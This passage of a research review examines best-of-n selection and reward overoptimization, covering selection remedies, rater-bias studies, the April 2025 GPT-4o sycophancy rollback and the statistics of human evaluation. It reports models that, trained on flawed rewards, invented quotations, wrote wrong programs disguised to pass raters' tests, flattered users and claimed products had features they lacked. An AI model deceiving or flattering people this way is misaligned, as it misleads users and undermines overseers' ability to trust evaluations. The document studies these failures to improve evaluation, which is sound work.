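The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B, the top four were 13.0 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. An n that is safe for a reward model and task may therefore become unsafe if the developer changes the base model.

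The team tested larger pools in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and four reward models scored them. None of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy up to n = 256 when given both the question and the answer. The researchers then removed the questions. With one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The 1% of answers it scored highest were 3.1 points less accurate than average without the question, compared with 5.4 points more accurate with it.

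The decline in the original test was probably due at least partly to the unfamiliar format, in which the answer took the question's place as the user's message. Two further tests suggest that the missing question wasn't the cause. When the team replaced each question with the words "[Question omitted]", the peak moved to n = 96 and the later fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Attaching the wrong question to each answer didn't produce a clear decline either. Another reward model kept improving up to n = 256 without the question.

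### Defects that small tests miss

A good result at small n says little about the very highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $d$ of ranks, their accuracy under best-of-n differs by at most

$$1-(1-d)^n \le nd$$

A defect in the top fraction $d$ therefore has little effect while n is far below $1/d$, and can have its full effect once n is far above $1/d$. In an invented example, the chance that an answer is correct equals its rank, so $Q(u) = u$. The last two columns of the table show the accuracy if every answer in the top 1% or the top 0.1% is wrong instead.

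| n | No defect | Top 1% wrong | Top 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 16 | 94% | 79% | 93% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% | 92% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 8% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 0% | 36% |

Someone who tested the last reward model only up to n = 16 would see accuracy climb from 50% to 93% and have no reason to expect trouble. Even at n = 64, accuracy would seem only to have leveled off. Tests with human raters have the same problem. Those of WebGPT, GopherCite and Bai's chat assistant all stopped at 64 candidates, where a defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result by at most 6 points.

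No finite test can rule out a later decline. For any curve measured up to some n, Gui and colleagues can construct another that is almost identical up to that point and later returns to the average. But the lemma also limits the possible loss when n is small. If a developer never uses more than 16 candidates, a defect in the top 0.1% can cause a loss of at most 1.6 points, however bad those answers are. A developer who plans to use n = 1,000 needs evidence from pools at least that large.

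### Pessimistic selection

The simplest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues used half of the PPE prompts to decide whether to set a cap and at what value, then tested the choice on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, this method raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. Choosing a cap this way requires a pool of answers whose true quality the developer already knows.

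Other researchers have tried to make a large n safe by changing how the winner is chosen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first work out how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal selector. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers, with quality and scores both between 0 and 1. Apart from constants, the shortfall in average quality is at most

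$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is larger if the base model rarely produces good answers. The first term shrinks with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base model. The average squared error among the winners can therefore be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. If the typical error is 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at n = 16 and reaches 1, the whole range of quality, at n = 400. This is a worst case, but the researchers construct examples in which the harm does grow at about this rate.

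Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become. It gives each answer $y$ a weight based on its score $\hat r(y)$,

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and picks an answer at random in proportion to these weights. The developer chooses $\beta$, and the algorithm sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top answer wins 75% of the time and the second-best 25%. With $\beta = 0.3$, the top three win 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Best-of-4 would always return the top answer. Once the pool is large enough, drawing more answers doesn't increase the selection pressure, because $\beta$ sets the limit.

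Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a small reward model, OASST, made Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than it was when giving a single answer. Pessimistic selection made it 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With larger reward models, the two methods often did about equally well, even though the researchers had picked the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic one. They suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

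Quality in subjective tasks comes in degrees, so pessimistic selection might help more there. But the theory measures the reward model's squared error against a true numerical quality, which comparisons between answers don't supply. Pessimistic selection also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on it as halving $\beta$, but leaves best-of-n unchanged.

### Caution about unfamiliar answers

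Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. Their method, called caution, adjusts each answer's score separately. They train a small network on typical answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal features. If the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unlike the training answers, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score.

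The team tested caution with OASST on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small open model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks also test how well it transfers. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
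|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The first column shows that accuracy can fall sharply outside programming when the reward model is weak and n is large. On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the fall and raised peak accuracy. But on the two harder benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer. A more accurate predictor worked slightly less well. The researchers attribute this to the predictor learning to predict unusual answers too.

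Some of the benefit may come from formatting, because familiarity is a useful clue when good answers tend to follow a standard format. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without the required final line first out of 1,000. Caution moved it to 996th. For another question, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

Caution is easier than pessimistic selection to apply to subjective tasks, because training the predictor requires only prompts and the base model's answers. Yu and colleagues expect it to work beyond reasoning tasks, but they tested it only on tasks where answers were right or wrong. In fiction or images, an unfamiliar candidate may be the most original one, and penalizing it would make the winners more alike. Caution also does little to prevent mistakes that are common among the candidates. If many of a chat assistant's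 answers already flatter the user, the predictor will find flattery familiar and won't penalize it.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block question whether best-of-n needs a complicated replacement. They judge it by win rate and find that it is close to the best possible method if n is well chosen. Their verdict is more favourable than Huang and colleagues' partly because a win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. The examples that make best-of-n look bad on average quality involve rare answers of much higher value, which hardly affect a win rate. Win rate may be the right standard for picking a story, but in medical advice one dangerous answer could matter more than many small improvements, and a win rate would count it as a single loss.

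They also propose a simpler way to stop large n from causing harm, which is to draw n answers and return a random one from the top $1/M$ by score. However large n becomes, the expected quality stays near the average of $Q$ over the top $1/M$ of ranks. In the invented example where the top 1% of answers are wrong, choosing from the top 1/16 gives 81% accuracy for any large n, while best-of-256 gives 8%. $M$ still has to be chosen well, since choosing from the top 1/64 would give only 36%.

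This rule suits subjective tasks in that it uses only the order of the scores. But Sriraman and Block give no experiments, and their guarantee requires the reward model to disagree with the true ranking on very few pairs. If it disagrees on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary pairs, the guaranteed limit on the harm from its errors is about $M\varepsilon$. In the Reddit project, reward models disagreed with individual raters on about 30% of pairs. At that rate the limit exceeds 100% for $M = 4$, so it guarantees nothing. Much of the 30% was probably inconsistency among raters, but nobody can measure how much without a true ranking. Where raters have opposed tastes, there may be no single true ranking.

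Each of these remedies also has a setting to choose: the cap on n, $\beta$, the size of caution's penalty or $M$. In mathematics, researchers can try many values and keep the one that gives the most accurate answers. In a subjective task, they would have to collect raters' verdicts on the answers selected at each value, which is as much work as measuring the best-of-n curve. If those raters favour confidently stated fabrications, their verdicts will lead the developer to a setting that produces more of them.

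## Cases in which raters approved of worse answers

People sometimes approve of confident fabrications, and in a few cases someone else could detect the error. Researchers had an answer key in a study of reading comprehension and programming, and in a study of assertive wording, the researchers checked the facts themselves. When OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, the public noticed the flattery within days.

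None of these cases involved best-of-n. The models in the answer-key study and the ChatGPT update were optimized with reinforcement learning, while the study of wording compared answers that already trained models had written in different tones. The cases are good evidence of what people overlook, but they don't show how large n must be before selection starts to exploit those oversights.

### Three minutes to check an answer

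Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), chose tasks with known answers so that they could grade the raters as well as the models. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 picked one of two answers to a question from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program was correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

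The team then retrained the models with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such answers and arguments, the other on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between raters' judgments and actual correctness (0.49).

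The raters were competent and careful. For the reading task, the team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the original model or the retrained one.

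| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. This falls just short of hidden overoptimization, which requires quality to fall, but the raters' approval was clearly no guide to quality. The last column covers only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per setup. Each increase therefore has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The raters also kept trying, using their full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spending slightly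 longer on the retrained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

However, at an ordinary reading speed, a rater could read only about a fifth of a passage that long in three minutes. Raters were already wrong about more than 40% of the original model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The reading results therefore come from people who could hardly check the answers. The programming raters were better able to check answers, and they also became less accurate after the model was trained, but there were only ten of them and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

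### Better arguments for wrong answers

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The retrained model defended one answer consistently and made subtler reasoning errors. On a question about open-access publishing, the original argued vaguely that publishers would have more money to invest. The retrained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater who agreed with it cited those statistics as a reason.

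Similarly, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, while the retrained model's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the retrained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater rejected it because its mistake was in a short, clearly separated function. The retrained model's wrong programs had fewer such functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the out-of-range errors that raters tended to look for first.

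The models could produce these results without intending to deceive, because they were rewarded for programs that passed easy tests and got better at writing them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, raters often chose "unsure" after that training, since it hadn't rewarded the model for arguing well. The models seem to have become convincing because the reward was flawed, not because of reinforcement learning as such.

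### A replication with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original project's code and found that the reward was more flawed than the original paper had disclosed. During training, the software cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. In the replication, each retrained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

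A model that can't see the full story can only learn to make its answers sound right. Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

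Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check long texts either. That limit is reasonable to study, but the paper had presented its training as standard practice. The replication makes it hard to believe that competent reading-comprehension training would usually lead raters to approve of worse answers.

The raters had the whole passage in front of them and still approved of most of the wrong answers. Chandna's team didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would also have become more likely to approve of the errors that remained after the fix. Even if they had, they could have approved fewer wrong answers overall. With 49% accuracy and the original approval rate of 46.7% for wrong answers, raters would approve about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers. With 72% accuracy and the later rate of 70.2%, they would approve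 about 20.

The programming result has had less scrutiny. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Chandna's team raised this possibility but did not retrain the programming model.

The flawed setup may be more realistic than the corrected one for subjective tasks, because GopherCite's reward model saw only one quotation and a chat assistant's reward model usually sees no sources.

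### Selecting with the same rewards

With the programming reward, best-of-n would probably have done better than reinforcement learning. Suppose that 35% of a model's programs for some problem are correct, and another 25% are wrong but pass the two easiest tests. When n is large, at least one candidate will almost certainly pass, and best-of-n returns one of the passing programs at random. The table shows the effect on the programs that users receive.

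| | One program | Best-of-n, large n |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 35% | 58% |
| wrong, but passes the easiest tests | 25% | 42% |
| wrong, and fails at least one of them | 40% | 0% |

This kind of selection can't lower accuracy, because every correct program passes the easiest tests. But a rater with two simple tests would miss every mistake that gets through, so the share of well-disguised errors rises along with accuracy. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, the first row would be zero and selection would return only disguised errors.

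The reading task is less promising. A reward model that hasn't seen the story can judge little besides how convincing an argument is, so selection might make the arguments more convincing while leaving accuracy near 50%. The original model already invented quotations, so a pool of 64 answers would probably include some plausible ones, though fewer than the retrained model produced. Nobody has measured how convincing the best of them would be.

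### Factual errors in a confident tone

Raters can also overlook errors in an answer that offers no false evidence but sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves as a stand-in for experts.

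The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as the article the model had to summarize.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
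| none | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they reported them less than a tenth as often. Someone who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that an assertive tone makes a model more accurate.

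The researchers' percentages come from small samples, with about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The difference between assertive and cautious answers could therefore be due to chance, and the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much less likely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points. However, the "experts" were the people running the study, who knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

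The crowdworkers were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They received £0.60 for checking two answers, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer. WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

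As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion of an answer and let it influence their other judgments.

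A separate group of crowdworkers, who scored answers from 1 to 5 overall by whatever criteria they thought important, gave even less weight to accuracy. A refusal lowered their scores far more than a factual error or an inconsistency did. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though this may be partly because a confident tone is more often justified in better answers.

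No reward model chose these answers, so their relevance to best-of-n depends on the correlation between crowdworker scores and assertiveness. If an evaluator kept the answer with the highest crowdworker score, and scores and assertiveness were both normally distributed, the best of 16 would be 1.2 standard deviations more assertive than an average answer, and the best of 64 would be 1.6. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, and candidates from one model with one prompt will differ less. But even a weaker correlation would make the selected answers more assertive, and crowdworkers would catch fewer of their errors.

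There is a little evidence that optimization makes answers sound more assertive in practice. In the study by Hosking's team, Llama 2 was the only model trained with reinforcement learning on its own outputs, and it sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The team treats this as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

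The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

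A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

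Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test mathematics, coding and chat performance, among other things. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

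OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They also report that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day.

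Complaints began almost immediately after everyone had the update. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had responded by changing the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

Different users liked the model in the A/B test and hated it a few days later, and they were answering different questions. An A/B test adds up many small reactions to single answers, and someone who enjoys a compliment has no reason to press thumbs-down. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. As in the example of vivid and muted images, the average rating can be good even when one group dislikes the result.

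The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, took longer to cause concern. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It was the default again for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

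OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' immediate approval still conflicted with these aims. Some found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

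This case supports only a limited conclusion about best-of-n, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish the size of the effect or the weight of the new signal. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as a win rate, so a developer who chose n, or chose between two reward models, by users' preferences could have made the same mistake. OpenAI had better information from a few experienced testers, but no metric to weigh against the users' approval.

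### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how much a verdict can depend on its timing. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B to advise customers of an imaginary online store. One learned from judgments made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgments made after a simulated outcome had shown whether the customer bought something suitable. A larger language model supplied both kinds of judgment.

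The team then recruited 200 people, half for each version, and gave them a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after the researchers told buyers whether the product met the requirement. The value of a choice was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

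| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Raters at first scored the two chatbots about the same, although the one trained on immediate judgments left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In the team's simulations, that chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the choices people made.

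Participants never rated the model as it was before training, so the human results don't show approval rising while quality fell, though the results from simulated customers do. The training also didn't use best-of-n, and for the model that people tested it didn't use a separate reward model. But the experiment shows a kind of error that raters couldn't have caught by being more careful, because someone who can't see a product can't tell whether a claim about it is true until it arrives.

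*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among real users. The study covered more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

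Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgment, and those conversations often contained signs of regret. Some people, for example, sent a message Claude had written for them and then complained that it didn't sound like them. Users who chose to leave feedback were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

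The same study did use best-of-n, but without human judges. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into this kind of behaviour, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used reward models to select among them. Even a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, and selecting with it did not reliably reduce such replies. Claude Opus 4.5 classified which replies were risky, and the prompts were deliberately unrepresentative. A test of whether people would notice the difference would have to show them the selected replies next to ordinary ones, and ask them again after they had acted on the advice.

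## What a panel of raters can and cannot detect

The customers of the imaginary store rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they learned what they had bought. Adding a thousand customers would have made the early rating more precise but no more accurate. Similarly, a larger panel of raters corrects only some of the errors in a best-of-n study, and a little algebra shows which ones.

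### Quality, shared bias and model error

Let $q$ be an answer's quality, meaning the verdict of someone who applied the instructions with full knowledge and unlimited time. The verdict of a real rater $j$ is

$$v_j = q + b + c_j$$

where $b$ is a bias that the whole pool of raters shares, such as a liking for confident detail, and $c_j$ covers that rater's own tastes and slips. Averaging over a large panel removes the $c_j$ and leaves $v = q + b$. A reward model trained on such verdicts learns to predict $v$, with some error $e$ of its own:

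$$r = q + b + e$$

Subtracting the panel's verdict from the score leaves $e$, because the shared bias $b$ is in both and cancels out. A panel from the same pool can therefore show that the reward model overrates an answer by the raters' own standards, but it cannot detect $b$. WebGPT's held-out reward model could not detect $b$ either, because it had learned the same bias. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of bias in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

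Raters from another pool, with bias $b'$, can reveal only the difference $b - b'$. If both pools overlook invented statistics, comparing their ratings won't detect that shared bias.

### Two cases that look the same to raters

Suppose that quality, bias and model error all follow normal distributions. The best of 64 answers then scores 2.34 standard deviations above average, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Anything that correlates with the score rises or falls along with it. For any component $x$ of the score, the average change is

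$$2.34 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

The table applies this to two invented cases.

| | Bias independent of quality | Bias opposed to quality |
|---|---|---|
| variance of quality | 1 | 1 |
| variance of bias | 1 | 4 |
| covariance of quality and bias | 0 | −1.5 |
| variance of model error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| change in score at n = 64 | +3.71 | +3.71 |
| change in raters' approval | +2.96 | +2.96 |
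| change in quality | +1.48 | −0.74 |

In the left column, quality improves, but approval rises twice as much. In the right column, approval rises by about 3 while quality falls by about 0.7. Raters can't tell the two cases apart, because their verdicts have a variance of 2 in both, and so does everything they could learn about the reward model's error. Adding raters or testing more values of n wouldn't help.

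The covariance of −1.5 means that each extra point of quality comes with 1.5 points less bias on average. This could happen if the best answers contained many caveats that raters took for weakness. In this model, quality falls with n whenever the bias drops by more than one point for each point of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection always improves the goal if the goal varies more than the total error does. That condition fails in both columns, so its failure doesn't mean that selection will do harm.

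A perfect judge would have spotted the problem before any selection. With normal distributions, raters in the right column would agree with that judge on only 38% of ordinary pairs, compared with 75% in the left column. Real raters agreed with researchers on 74% of pairs for WebGPT and 77% in the Reddit project. If the researchers were good judges of quality and everything were normally distributed, best-of-n could not have made quality worse at any n. The remaining danger is that bias may behave differently among the highest-scoring answers, and we can learn almost nothing about those from ordinary pairs.

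### How many comparisons a curve needs

Even the errors that a panel can detect take a lot of comparisons. To distinguish a win rate of $p_1$ at one n from $p_2$ at another, using a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of success, the number of comparisons needed at each n is about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

A study needs about 3,900 comparisons at each n to reliably detect a difference between 68% and 65%. With 500, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of calculation for automatic benchmarks and also uses a 3-point difference as its example.

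Few evaluations have come close to these numbers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. With 100 comparisons at each n, a test would detect the difference between 68% and 65% about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would report a difference where none exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and found some form of significance test in only 24% of them.

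Showing that selection helps at all is far easier. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a 90% chance of detecting a preference requires roughly $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments, where $\delta$ is the win rate's distance from 50%. A win rate of 68% therefore requires only about 80 judgments. This is why the benefit of best-of-64 is well established, even though the shape of the curve beyond it is not. Lee also warns that an inconclusive result often means the study was too small, and shouldn't count as evidence that two systems are equal.

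Lee suggests estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. That is risky for small differences, because an estimate from 50 judgments has a standard error of 7 percentage points. It is safer to decide what size of decline would matter and calculate the number of judgments needed to detect it.

Researchers need far fewer comparisons if raters compare the winners at two values of n directly. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, win rates of 65% and 68% against the same base model imply that raters would prefer the better of the two winners 53.4% of the time. Detecting that preference takes about 1,700 comparisons in total, compared with 7,800 to detect the difference between two separate win rates. It is also better to collect one verdict on each of many prompts than several verdicts on a few. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*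 (2024) found that this worked better when the measure was a count of wins, but not when it was based on the size of errors.

### Rare and severe failures

A win rate gives every lost comparison the same weight. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a base model's answers contains lethal medical advice, and that the reward model scores these answers above all others. Best-of-64 would return one of them 0.64% of the time. Even if raters rejected every one, the win rate would fall by at most 0.64 points, too small a drop to detect with 3,900 comparisons. But counting the lethal answers would reveal the problem, because those comparisons would include about 25 of them, while the same number of unselected answers would probably include none.

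If raters find no failures in $N$ answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about $3/N$, or one in 1,300 for 3,900 answers. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day could produce more than 700 failures daily. The limit also assumes that raters recognize every failure. If they recognize only 30% of failures, the limit rises to one in 390.

Several methods try to get more information from each sample. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Others extrapolate, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with reliable results. The set contained 25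 paraphrases of each request and was split at random, so most of the unseen requests probably had paraphrases in the first group.

Forecasting for a much larger group of users is harder. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), forecasts of the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 misuse queries had an average logarithmic error of at least 1.2, or a factor of three or more, even when the researchers had evaluated 1,000 queries. These methods also need a reliable way to recognize a failure. For best-of-n, an easy first step is to draw much larger pools than the product will use and have specialists read the top-scoring answers.

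### Choosing and reporting on the same votes

Suppose a team tests six values of n with 500 comparisons each, and the true win rate is 65% at all of them. The highest of the six measured rates will be 67.7% on average. If the team picks that n and reports its win rate from the same votes, it will overstate the rate by nearly 3 points on average. The team will also probably see a decline that isn't there, because five times out of six the n with the highest measured rate won't be the largest one, and win rates will seem to fall after it.

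The same thing can happen when people's votes decide which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, whose operators let companies test unreleased models privately. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only the best score is running a form of best-of-n that selects the best of several models by public vote, rather than the best of several answers by reward model.

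Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The team also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

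Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed. It calculated that the best of 50 identical models would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It also pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

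The operators have the stronger argument about luck. A gap of 17 points is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, and 11 points is about 1.6 percentage points of win rate. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, also separates luck from real differences between versions, and argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job. But the best version by votes is the one with the highest $q + b$. If users like flattery, testing 27 versions favours the most flattering ones, and fresh votes from the same users will confirm the choice because they remove only the inflation from chance.

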